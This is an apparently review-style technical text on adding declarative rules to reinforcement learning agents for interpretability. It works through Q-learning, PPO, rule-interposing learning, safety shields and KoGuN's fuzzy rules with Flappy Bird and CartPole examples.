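# Injecting declarative knowledge and high-level rules into reinforcement learning to obtain interpretable behaviour

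## Reinforcement learning, declarative rules and interpretability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Widely used methods store what the agent has learned in a neural network, and people cannot tell from the network's weights why the agent chose an action. One line of research guides the agent's actions with explicit knowledge, such as if-then rules, a decision tree or a set of named concepts, so that people can understand at least that part of its behaviour. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, attribute several of the field's weaknesses, including poor interpretability, to its neglect of "declarative domain knowledge of facts, relations and rules".

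### How an agent learns a game

The small video game Flappy Bird can introduce the basic concepts. The player guides a bird through gaps between pairs of pipes with a single control, a flap of the wings. In the PyGame Learning Environment's *FlappyBird*, a version for experiments with learning agents, the agent earns 1 point for each pipe the bird passes. It loses 1 point, and the game ends, when the bird touches a pipe or the ground or flies off the top of the screen. These points are the reward, and the agent gets no other information about the purpose of the game.

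A state describes the situation at one moment. The game can supply it as eight numbers: the bird's height and vertical speed and, for each of the next two pairs of pipes, the distance and the upper and lower edges of the gap. The actions are to flap or to do nothing. According to the PyGame Learning Environment's *Source code for ple.games.flappybird*, gravity adds 1 to the falling speed in every frame, up to 10 pixels per frame, while a flap cancels the fall and sends the bird upward at about 8 pixels per frame. The agent has to discover all of this by playing.

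A policy maps states to the agent's actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward, and most methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and 30 frames per second, the reward for a pipe that the bird will pass in one second counts for about 0.74 of its full value now.

Delay is a difficulty in itself. A badly timed flap can make a crash unavoidable several frames before it happens, and no reward marks the flap as the mistake. Q-values deal with this. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there and playing as well as possible afterwards, so an agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, in the form that Saulières (2026) gives in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the estimate after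 every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ in that state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the bird is just above a pipe and the agent rates "do nothing" at 0.2. It does nothing, crashes and receives −1. The game is over, so there is no future value to add and the bracket equals −1.2. With α = 0.1, the estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.08. If flapping is rated no higher in that state, the update for the previous frame uses the lower value, and over many games the penalty reaches the earlier action that led to the crash. The agent also has to try actions with low estimates, in case those estimates are wrong, so it usually takes a random action some fraction of the time.

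A table of Q-values is practical only when there are few states. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN). The network took the last four screen images of an Atari game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and returned one Q-value for each action. It outperformed earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three, without any information about what a ball or a paddle is. The design was the same for every game, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for one game could not play another well.

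Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, trains a policy network directly. The network's outputs are probabilities of actions, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the others. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, added a brake, because large updates can wreck a policy that was working. For each action they take the ratio ρ between its new and its old probability and maximise the average of

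min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A, the advantage, measures how much better the action was than the agent expected. With ε = 0.2, if the old policy flapped with probability 0.5 in some state and the flap turned out well, training gains nothing by raising that probability above 0.6. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO reached 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

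### Why a trained network is hard to read

Anyone who has such a network can print out every weight, but the weights are hard to interpret. For a game with four actions, the network of Mnih and colleagues has about 677,000 weights, and a single decision takes roughly three million multiplications. The input is no easier to follow. In the Flappy Bird experiment of *Internal Model from Observations for Reward Shaping* (2018), the agent's state consisted of four grey frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 25,600 brightness values instead of the eight numbers above. Usually no single weight stands for "pipe" or "too low". If the network makes such distinctions at all, it does so through many weights that also serve other purposes.

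A high score in Flappy Bird does not show why a network flaps. It may flap because the bird is low, or because of some pattern on the screen that happened to coincide with low birds during training. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a practical reason to want readable policies, which engineers could examine before deployment to check that decisions rest on meaningful relations and not on spurious features.

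### Declarative and procedural knowledge

Declarative knowledge consists of facts and rules stated explicitly and separately from the procedure that uses them. Procedural knowledge is know-how that exists only in the steps of a procedure. *Declarative Learning-Based Programming as An Interface to AI Systems* (Kordjamshidi, Roth and Kersting, 2019) describes the declarative style as programming for the "what" and not the "how".

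Zhang and Sridharan, in *A Survey of Knowledge-based Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, illustrate declarative knowledge with Prolog, an early logic programming language. The rule "fly(B) :- bird(B)" states that all birds fly, and the fact "bird(tweety)" states that Tweety is a bird. A Prolog system concludes from these that Tweety flies, though neither line contains instructions for reaching that conclusion. Declarative knowledge can also describe actions by their preconditions and effects. To stack block X on block Y, a robot must be holding X and Y must be clear; afterwards, X is on Y and the robot no longer holds X. A symbolic planner is a program that reasons over such descriptions to search for a sequence of actions, which can be long, that reaches a goal.

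In Flappy Bird, "a flap raises the bird" and "touching the ground ends the game" are declarative knowledge. A trained network that flaps at the right moments has procedural knowledge of the game, but it contains no statement that an engineer could take out, correct and put into another agent.

### One rule in several notations

A rule pairs a condition on the situation with an action, a set of allowed actions or a skill, meaning a longer stretch of behaviour with its own learned policy. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use one for Flappy Bird that amounts to "if the bird is too low, flap". In first-order logic they write it as

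lower(pos(bird), thresh) ⊃ flap

where "⊃" means "implies". In answer set programming, a family of languages for logical rules, it becomes

flap ← pos(bird) < thresh

Neither version fixes the threshold, so someone has to choose it. They might have the rule apply when the bird is too low, meaning less than 40 pixels above the lower edge of the next 100-pixel-high gap.

This cut-off is abrupt, so a difference of one pixel can switch the rule on or off. A fuzzy rule uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In *KoGuN*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2020) give the example of a learner driver who knows to steer left when the car is far to the right of the road's middle, but has no exact definition of "far". They define a "large" deviation x by the membership function clip(0.5x − 1, 0, 1), which is 0 up to a deviation of 2, 0.5 at 3, and 1 from 4 onwards.

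A fuzzy rule for the bird could be "IF the bird is low AND the bird is falling fast THEN flap". The value of "low" could rise from 0 at the middle of the gap to 1 at its lower edge, 50 pixels below, and the value of "falling fast" from 0 at rest to 1 at the top speed of 10. A bird 25 pixels below the middle and falling at 8 is then low to degree 0.5 and falling fast to degree 0.8. AND usually takes the smaller value, so the rule recommends a flap with strength 0.5. Unlike the crisp rule, the fuzzy rule allows other considerations to change the decision.

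### Where the knowledge can enter

A designer can add declarative knowledge to an agent in several places, and the choice of place affects how much of that knowledge remains visible after training.

- Overriding an action: the network proposes an action, and a rule replaces it if the two conflict, as in the system of Zhang, Gao and colleagues.
- Blending with the network's output: the rules and the network each produce a preference for every action, and the agent acts on a weighted sum of the two, which is the approach of KoGuN.
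- Setting the initial weights: an expert's decision tree supplies the starting point of the policy, and training then adjusts it.
- Planning subtasks: a symbolic planner decides what to do next, for instance fetch the key and then open the door, and a separately learned policy carries out each subtask.
- Supplying concepts: the agent receives or computes quantities with human names, such as the height of the bird and the position of the gap, and chooses its action from those.
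- Shaping training: the knowledge influences what the agent tries, what reward it receives or how it updates its estimates, and the finished network may then act alone.

Recent work on sample efficiency, or how much experience an agent needs to learn, mostly takes the last route. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) take partial policies from small versions of a task, where good performance is easy to reach, and express them as logical rules for harder versions. The rules make some actions more likely during exploration and rescale the Q-values during exploitation. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) applies logical rules to PPO using a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each state-action pair, and compares two ways of using that signal in training.

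### Symbol grounding

All of these approaches need a way to decide in each frame whether "the bird is too low" is true. Symbol grounding is the task of making that decision from raw input. With the eight-number state, this takes one subtraction, but the comparison is still easy to reverse. The PyGame Learning Environment measures height from the top of the screen downward, so a low bird has a large value. If the rule "pos(bird) < thresh" were copied unchanged into the game, the agent would flap when the bird is too high.

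When the input is pixels, a detector must first find the bird and the pipes. A programmer can write the detector, for instance by matching small template images against the screen, or a network can learn it. A learned detector brings a subtler risk, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains with a self-driving car. The car must stop by rule for a pedestrian or a red light, and it learns to recognise both only from feedback on whether stopping was correct. Since either one requires a stop, the "red light" detector can learn to respond to pedestrians too without causing any wrong decisions, an error the paper calls a reasoning shortcut. Any explanation of a stop for a pedestrian would then cite a red light. The error becomes more harmful when a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road, because a pedestrian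 detected only as a red light no longer stops the car.

The rule is still readable, but its terms do not refer to what they should. Accuracy on the original task does not reveal this fault. Labelled examples of each concept can prevent it, but Marconato and colleagues regard finding a remedy that needs little annotation as an open problem.

### Interpretability and simulatability

Glanois and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, which many writers conflate. A model is interpretable if a person can understand it as it stands. Explainability involves applying an outside method, usually after training, to produce an account of the model's decisions. A policy that consists of rules is interpretable by construction. For an opaque network, researchers often train a second, readable model, most commonly a decision tree, to imitate its choices. Wherever this surrogate imitates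 the network imperfectly, it describes a decision the network did not make. Of the works on readable policies in his survey, Saulières counts 54 that learn such a policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate.

Interpretability can be defined more precisely as simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what a model will do. Applying the crisp flapping rule, for example, takes one subtraction and one comparison. Glanois and colleagues point out that size matters more here than the type of model, since nobody can follow a very deep decision tree by hand, but a person can follow a neural network with only a few hidden units. They also define a weaker property, decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to make intuitive sense by itself. Both properties can hold for one component of an agent and fail for another. A planner's list of subtasks may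 be easy to follow while the networks that carry them out are opaque, so anyone who calls an agent interpretable should specify which component they mean.

One objection to injecting knowledge this way is that the resulting behaviour is interpretable only to the extent that the knowledge covers it. Another is that whoever supplies the knowledge must already have the desired solution in mind.

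## Rules that override the agent's chosen action

Rules can steer a learning agent by replacing actions that conflict with them, leaving the agent's neural network unchanged. Zhang and colleagues, whose flapping rule for Flappy Bird appears above, applied this to a DQN and called the method rule-interposing learning. Shielding, a related technique from research on safe reinforcement learning, uses a model of the environment to work out which actions to block.

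### How the override works

In rule-interposing learning, a rule is a pair (η, δ). The condition η is a first-order logic statement about the situation, and δ is the set of actions the rule recommends when η is true. At each step, the program finds the actions that every rule with a true condition recommends. If no condition is true, the agent takes the action the network chose.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and there is a trap to its left. A rule about traps allows every move except left. A rule about the goal, which lies up and to the right, allows only up and right. The intersection is {up, right}, so if the network proposes down, the program can replace it with a random choice between up and right. If another rule allowed only left, the intersection would be empty. The method would then ignore all the rules for that step, so the trap rule would no longer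 protect the agent.

The program does not override every conflicting choice. It does so with probability

Pₜ = p₀ · γᵗ

where p₀ is the initial probability, γ is a decay rate and t is the time. (The same letter γ also stands for the discount factor in the printed algorithm, but that is a separate quantity.) Acceleration rules are heuristics that help early in training, when the network's estimates are poor, and then give way to the network. Zhang and colleagues set p₀ = 1 and γ = 0.8 for them, so the probability is about 0.107 at t = 10 and 0.012 at t = 20. Safety rules have p₀ = 1 and γ = 1. They override every conflicting action throughout training, including the random actions that the agent takes to explore.

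How long an acceleration rule lasts depends on what t counts, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In the printed algorithm, t counts the steps within one episode (one game) and restarts at 1 in the next. The rules would then never be phased out, but they would matter only at the start of each game. The probabilities 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on add up to 4, so the program would override at most four actions per game on average. At 30 frames per second, the rules would be almost inactive after two-thirds of a second, perhaps before the bird reached a pipe. The accompanying text instead describes the network replacing the rules over "more rounds of training", which suggests that t counts episodes. The rules would then be almost inactive after 20 games.

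### Results in four games

Zhang and colleagues compared a plain DQN with an identical network plus rules. They tested acceleration rules in three games:

- In Flappy Bird, two rules keep the bird from flying too high or too low while it passes between a pair of pipes. They apply only when the bird is less than its own size away from one of the pipes.
- In Space War, the player's plane moves left or right and shoots continuously at enemy planes that dive from the top of the screen. The rules move it towards the enemy that is horizontally nearest.
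- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The rules move the paddle towards the side the ball is on.

| Game | Extra reward after the same training time | Training time saved in reaching the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 107.55% | 31.97% |
| Space War | 81.82% | 7.93% |
| Flappy Bird | 7.67% | 20.00% |

Both measures improved in all three games, but the sizes of the gains are hard to interpret. Space War has the smallest saving in time but a very large gain in reward, while Flappy Bird shows the reverse, so the result depends heavily on the reward level or the moment chosen for the comparison. The table also has no error margins, even though reinforcement learning results often vary a good deal between runs.

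Gao, Lin and colleagues (2020) presented the same system in *Embedding High-Level Knowledge into DQNs to Learn Faster and More Safely*, a two-page paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. It has learning curves for the four games but no table, so the percentages appear only in the longer 2019 paper. It also omits the decay rate of 0.8 and the treatment of conflicts, and it defines t as "the timestamp" but doesn't specify when the count restarts.

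The rules in both versions appear to contain misprints. The Flappy Bird rules, as printed, make the bird flap when it is close to the upper pipe and do nothing when it is close to the lower one, which would steer it into the nearer pipe. Both Space War rules recommend moving left, whichever side the enemy is on. The program that produced the results presumably used the correct rules, since the printed ones would hardly have helped. Anyone who knows the game can spot such a mistake by reading two lines, which is not possible when the mistake is in a network's weights.

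The fourth game, Grid World, tested a single safety rule, which forbids any move into a neighbouring trap. The agent loses 1 point per move and 600 for falling into a trap, which ends the game, and it earns 100 for reaching the destination. Its early results were much better than those of the learner without the rule. The agent never entered a trap during training, because the rule blocks every move into one. The experiment confirms that the program worked, but it did not test the method on dangers that are harder to recognise.

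Zhang and colleagues also changed the screen size in Space War. This makes it a new game for a DQN, but the condition "the nearest enemy is on the left" keeps its meaning, and the same rules sped up learning again. Reusing rules this way is a practical advantage of keeping the knowledge in a separate module.

### What remains readable after training

An acceleration rule affects which experiences the network learns from. Once the rule has faded, the network chooses actions without it, and its weights are as hard to interpret as those of any other DQN. An engineer can use the rule to understand how training began, but not to explain why the finished agent flaps when it does.

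Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic. They observed that some rules became "obsolete" by the end of training because the network had learned to do what the rules recommended. They argue that this increases confidence in the network, and they regard the rules as a starting point for explaining it. The argument has some merit, since a network that still violated a sensible rule after long training would be a cause for concern. But agreement is evidence only about the situations the rule covers, which in Flappy Bird are the moments when the bird is about to touch a pipe. Even then, the network may flap for a different reason from the one in the rule. The paper does not report how often the network and the rules agreed, though this would have been easy to count.

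The paper's conclusion lists "high-level interpretability" among the benefits that the experiments confirmed. The experiments measured average reward and average Q-value. Nobody tested whether people could predict or explain the agent's actions better with the rules than without them, so the claim is based only on how readable the rules are.

Safety rules are a better case because they remain active. When a rule blocks a move, the reason is exact, such as that the agent did not move left because there was a trap on the left. The rule does not explain why the agent then went up rather than right. The network also depends on the rule, because an agent that has never fallen into a trap has not learned the penalty for doing so. If an engineer removed the rule after training, the network's Q-values for moves into traps would be little more than guesses.

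### Shields that plan ahead

The Grid World rule checks only one move ahead. That is not enough in a game like Flappy Bird, where a mistake can make a crash unavoidable well before it happens. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* with a shield, a component that blocks an action if it could lead to a violation at any later time.

A designer supplies a safety specification and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of how the environment can behave. The specification is written in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A program then treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment, and finds all the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

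Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The program derives from these facts that the agent must not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow add 6 litres, which would bring a tank at 93 litres to 99, still below the limit, but a tank at 94 litres to 100. The program computed the 93-litre threshold, which was not in the specification, by solving a game with 602 states in less than a second.

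The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice, as rule-interposing learning does. A shield that acts afterwards can also let the agent rank several actions, and then carries out the highest-ranked safe one instead of picking at random. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best route.

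In either arrangement, the shield restricts the agent as little as the abstraction permits. It has to stay in place after training. If the shield replaces unsafe actions without a penalty, nothing trains the agent to stop proposing them, and even a penalty doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

In a simulated driving task, the shielded agent learned faster and never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's performance. But the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, so this test avoided the symbol grounding problem. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a model of when each action is unsafe.

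### Reweighting actions by their safety

A robot or car often has to judge danger from imperfect sensors. If a detector reports an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, a shield that only accepts or rejects actions has to round this to "obstacle" or "no obstacle". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses the probability directly in the rules. In the paper's example, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. With the detector's 0.8, accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

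The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, a′) π(a′ | s)

Here π is the network's policy, π⁺ is the shielded policy, and the sum runs over all actions a′. Suppose the network would accelerate with probability 0.7 and brake with probability 0.3, and that accelerating is safe with probability 0.2 and braking with probability 0.9. The products are 0.14 and 0.27, and dividing each by their sum, 0.41, gives a probability of about 0.34 for accelerating and 0.66 for braking. The chance that the agent's next action is safe rises from 0.41 to about 0.66. Yang and colleagues prove that this reweighting never makes a policy less safe, as measured by the rules.

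The agent in this example still accelerates about a third of the time, although under the rules that action is 80 percent likely to be unsafe. Only an action with a safety probability of exactly 0 is never chosen. Training therefore also includes a separate penalty on unsafe policies, which pushes the network itself towards safer choices.

Reweighting also avoids a problem in training. When a shield only rejects actions, the policy network may be updated as if its own probabilities had produced the action the agent took, which can prevent it from finding the best policy. With reweighting, the final probabilities change smoothly with the network's output, so training can adjust the network through the shield's formula.

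Yang and colleagues tested the method in two grid games and a car-racing game, with five training runs for each configuration. With accurate sensors, their agents committed 50.2% fewer violations than PPO and 25.7% fewer than agents with a rejecting shield, and they earned slightly more reward than both. With noisy sensors, the reductions were 51.3% and 24.5%. In the car-racing game, the sensors detected grass next to the car but did not account for the car's momentum, and the agent with the rejecting shield left the track 18% more often than plain PPO.

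Rules that look further ahead would help with momentum, but the time needed to evaluate them rises steeply. In a version of Pacman, extending the rules from one step to three reduced violations by about 30% but increased evaluation time from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. At four steps, evaluation took 27 seconds.

### Shields in 2025 and 2026

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) review shielding, a technique several of them helped to invent. The best methods can compute shields for environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Most early uses were in computer games, and the first uses in robotics and autonomous driving are recent. Könighofer and colleagues stress that every guarantee is relative to the model. A shield can ensure that the agent never enters a state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that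 a vision system recognises the object in front of it.

Many current shields tolerate a small risk, because a ban on all risk can rule out useful behaviour. In one of the review's demonstrations, a drone delivers a package among buildings while wind sometimes pushes it off course. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone take a long detour. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of collision within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings. With these shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

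A standard probabilistic shield can let an agent's total risk exceed the set limit, because it checks each step separately. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step task in which a risky action leads to disaster with probability 0.1 each time and the total risk must not exceed 0.1. At each step, the shield checks whether the agent could still stay within the limit from that point on. It always could, so the shield allows the risky action every time. An agent that takes it at all four steps meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

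Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can always enforce the limit without ever interfering with an agent that already respects it. In their counterexample, chance takes the agent to one of two states, each of which offers a risky action. An agent that would take the risk in only one of them stays within the limit of 0.5, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to fail. The shield observes only the state that occurs, so it cannot distinguish these agents and must either block some harmless ones or let some dangerous ones through. Heck and colleagues also offer shields that guarantee the limit and become more permissive as they process more records of the agent's behaviour.

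Other recent work tries to rely less on a complete model. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield uses a model estimated from the agent's experience and changes as new data arrive. The agent has to explore actions whose risk is still uncertain, which creates a trade-off between safety now and a better shield later.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) extends probabilistic logic shields from single actions to whole skills, such as driving to the next intersection. The safety of a skill is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps, so ten steps that are each 95% safe make a skill that is about 60% safe. A neural network learns to estimate this value from experience, without a model of the environment. In a simulated city where the agent sometimes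 had to repeat its previous move, the method reduced violations by 75% compared with a one-step shield, and by 98% when the safety estimates had been trained beforehand. The experiments assumed correct rules and perfect sensors. The method is also somewhat less readable than a one-step shield, because a person can still read the rule for a single step but a network judges whether a whole skill is safe.

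Shields computed from a model are also hard to read. The designer's specification may be one line long, but the shield is usually a large table that lists the allowed actions for every state without giving reasons. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, break the explanation of this table into a hierarchy of small decision trees. Suppose a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed. Because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away, the top tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are too risky. A tree for critical situations then shows that only braking is safe at less than 5 metres. A last tree shows that keeping the speed would take the car to position 5, where even braking could not prevent a collision.

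These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield. They show why an action is forbidden, but when several actions are safe, the network still chooses among them.

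## Fuzzy rules blended with a neural network

KoGuN, short for knowledge guided policy network, blends action preferences from written rules with those from a neural network. Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind rule-interposing learning) designed it for knowledge that is vague or covers only some situations, such as the learner driver's rule about steering back to the middle of the road.

### From rules to preferences

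A KoGuN rule has one or more conditions and recommends one action. If μ₁ to μₖ are the degrees of truth of its conditions, the strength of the rule is

strength = β₀ · min( β₁μ₁, β₂μ₂, …, βₖμₖ )

Here β₁ to βₖ are weights on the individual conditions and β₀ is a weight on the whole rule. They normally start at 1, so the rules initially work exactly as their designer wrote them. Training then adjusts the weights along with the rest of the policy.

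The fuzzy rule "IF the bird is low AND the bird is falling fast THEN flap" has an initial strength of 0.5 when its conditions have degrees of truth 0.5 and 0.8, because the smaller value sets the strength. If training raises the weight on "low" to 1.4 and lowers the weight on the whole rule to 0.9, the first condition's value becomes 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 and the second stays at 0.8. The smaller value is now 0.7, so the rule's strength is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

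If several rules recommend the same action, KoGuN uses the largest of their strengths as the preference for that action, because the rules are alternatives for different situations. For example, if a second rule recommended flapping with strength 0.2, the preference for flapping would stay at 0.63. The rules' output is a list p with one preference per action.

For continuous actions, such as the thrust of an engine, KoGuN applies the membership function of the rule's conclusion in reverse to convert the rule's strength into an action value. If membership in "strong thrust" rises evenly from 0 with the engine off to 1 at full power, a strength of 0.63 means 63% thrust. When several rules concern the same control, KoGuN averages their values, weighted by strength.

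### Six rules for CartPole

CartPole is a standard test in which the agent balances a hinged pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The game ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the velocity of its tip. Zhang and colleagues wrote six rules:

1. If the pole leans left and its tip is moving left, push left.
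2. If the pole leans right and its tip is moving right, push right.
3. If the pole is nearly upright and its tip is moving left, push left.
4. If the pole is nearly upright and its tip is moving right, push right.
5. If the pole is nearly upright and almost still, and the cart is left of centre and moving left, push right.
6. If the pole is nearly upright and almost still, and the cart is right of centre and moving right, push left.

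Rules 1 to 4 balance the pole, and rules 5 and 6 are meant to keep the cart near the centre. Rule 5 may work badly because a push to the right tips an upright pole to the left, and rule 1 then pushes the cart left again, towards the edge it was supposed to leave. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are not well crafted.

### The refine module and the mixture

A second component, the refine module, corrects the rules' preferences and supplies preferences for situations the rules do not cover. It takes the list p and returns a refined list p′, using a sigmoid function to keep the entries between 0 and 1. The correction must depend on the state because the same preference can be right in one state and wrong in another.

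Zhang and colleagues tried two designs. The simpler one is an ordinary network that receives the state and p together. In the other, networks called hypernetworks read the state and output the weights of a small network, which turns p into p′. For CartPole, the small network has 162 weights and biases, with two inputs, 32 hidden units and two outputs. The hypernetworks recompute all 162 for every state.

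For tasks with separate actions, the agent chooses according to the probabilities

softmax( (w₁p + w₂p′) / τ )

where w₁ + w₂ = 1. The softmax function turns preferences into probabilities that add up to 1, and the temperature τ, set to 0.1, exaggerates the differences between them. The weight w₁ on the rules falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.1 over the course of training. The rules thus lose influence, as the acceleration rules in rule-interposing learning do, but they never disappear entirely.

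Suppose that in some state the rules' preferences for two actions are (0.6, 0.2) and the refined preferences are (0.1, 0.9), so that the two components disagree. At the start of training the sums are

- 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45 for the action the rules favour
- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 for the other action

Dividing by τ turns the difference of 0.04 into 0.4, and the softmax then gives the rules' action a probability of about 60%. At the end of training, the same preferences give sums of 0.15 and 0.83, so the probability of the rules' action falls to about 0.1%.

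During training, PPO updates the rule weights only through the term w₁p. Zhang and colleagues blocked updates to the rules through the refine module, because a network that has not yet learned anything useful could spoil them. The refine module therefore has to adapt to the rules, which adapt to it less directly.

### Results on four tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared KoGuN with plain PPO on CartPole, Flappy Bird and two versions of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, one with discrete engine commands and the other with continuous thrust. Averaged over five runs, KoGuN needed far fewer updates than PPO to reach a good policy in all four tasks. The rules alone performed poorly, so they did not give the agent a ready-made solution.

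In CartPole, the agent normally earns a point for every step the pole stays up. A further experiment gave the agent its accumulated points only every 50, 100 or 250 steps, so an agent that dropped the pole after 30 steps learned nothing from the attempt. With longer delays, plain PPO hardly learned at all. KoGuN still learned effective policies, because even mediocre rules kept the pole up long enough for some reward to arrive.

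Two ablation experiments tested the design by removing or replacing one part of it. On CartPole, the agent learned faster with trainable rule weights than with fixed ones, and the rules alone also performed better as training continued. Across the four tasks, hypernetworks gave better results overall than the ordinary network.

Other researchers have used adapted versions of KoGuN as a baseline, with mixed results. In *Flexible Attention-Based Multi-Policy Fusion for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chiu, Tuan and colleagues (2022) gave KoGuN simple if-else programs, such as one for picking up a key, and compared it with their own system, KIAN. They trained each agent on an easy version of a task and tested it on a harder one without further training. In one of the three tasks, DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The other two use a simulated robot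 arm.

| Task | Harder version | Plain RL | KoGuN | KIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, trained on a 5×5 grid | 8×8 grid | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| DoorKey, trained on a 5×5 grid | 16×16 grid | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Pushing an object | Five times the goal range | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Picking up and placing an object | Five times the goal range | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

KoGuN transferred much better than plain reinforcement learning on the grids, but worse on the object-pushing task. Chiu and colleagues also note that KoGuN's network takes a fixed number of knowledge sources, so adding a new one requires retraining most of the system.

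Wolf and Musolesi (2023), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of KoGuN that feeds the advice into the network along with the state and leaves out the separate term w₁p. It scored 0.90 on a task with lava to avoid, against 0.62 for PPO. On an 8×8 DoorKey grid it scored only 0.03, while their own method scored 0.94. Because of these changes to KoGuN, the low score is weak evidence of how the original mixture would perform.

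### What the rule weights explain

Zhang and colleagues present KoGuN as a way to learn faster. The claim that it is also explainable comes from Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They write that the network only "slightly" fine-tunes the final action, so the rule weights β illustrate how each piece of human knowledge influences the agent's decisions.

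This description does not fit the end of training, when the rules have a weight of 0.1 and the refined preferences have 0.9. In the example above, the rules' term then favours one action by 0.4 after division by τ, while the network's term favours the other by 7.2. If rule strengths stay between 0 and 1, the rules' term can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most about 1,100 at the start of training and about 2.7 at the end. For the network's term, the maximum rises from about 20 to about 8,100. Training can push the weights β above 1, but a rule would need a strength of 9 to match the network's largest possible contribution at the end of training.

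The rules also affect the decision indirectly, because the refine module takes p as its input, and this gives the survey some support. The module may have learned to agree with the rules in most states, and the rules would then predict the agent's actions well. But the weights β do not measure this indirect influence, which passes through a small network that changes from state to state.

Qing and colleagues describe a more suitable measure, fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the behaviour of the agent it explains. For KoGuN, this could mean counting how often the trained agent takes the action the rules rate highest. The survey does not report this figure, but the rules performed poorly on their own, which suggests that it would not be high, at least with the rules' initial weights.

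The weights are also hard to interpret within the rules. Nauck (2000), in *Adaptive Rule Weights in Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, argued that learned weights make a fuzzy system less readable, because changing the fuzzy sets could have the same effect and people would be able to see the change. He recommended that learning adjust the fuzzy sets directly. With a weight of 1.4 on "low", the wording of the rule stays the same, but the rule now treats a bird 25 pixels below the middle of the gap as low to degree 0.7 instead of 0.5. At the lower edge of the gap the value is 1.4, which is no longer a degree of truth because those cannot exceed 1.

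A weight that is still 1 after training is also ambiguous. It may mean that the designer's rule was right, or that another rule was always stronger. Because KoGuN's formulas use a minimum and a maximum, an update can change only the strongest rule for each action, and within that rule only the overall weight and the weight on the condition with the lowest value.

### Mixtures and rule sets that are easier to read

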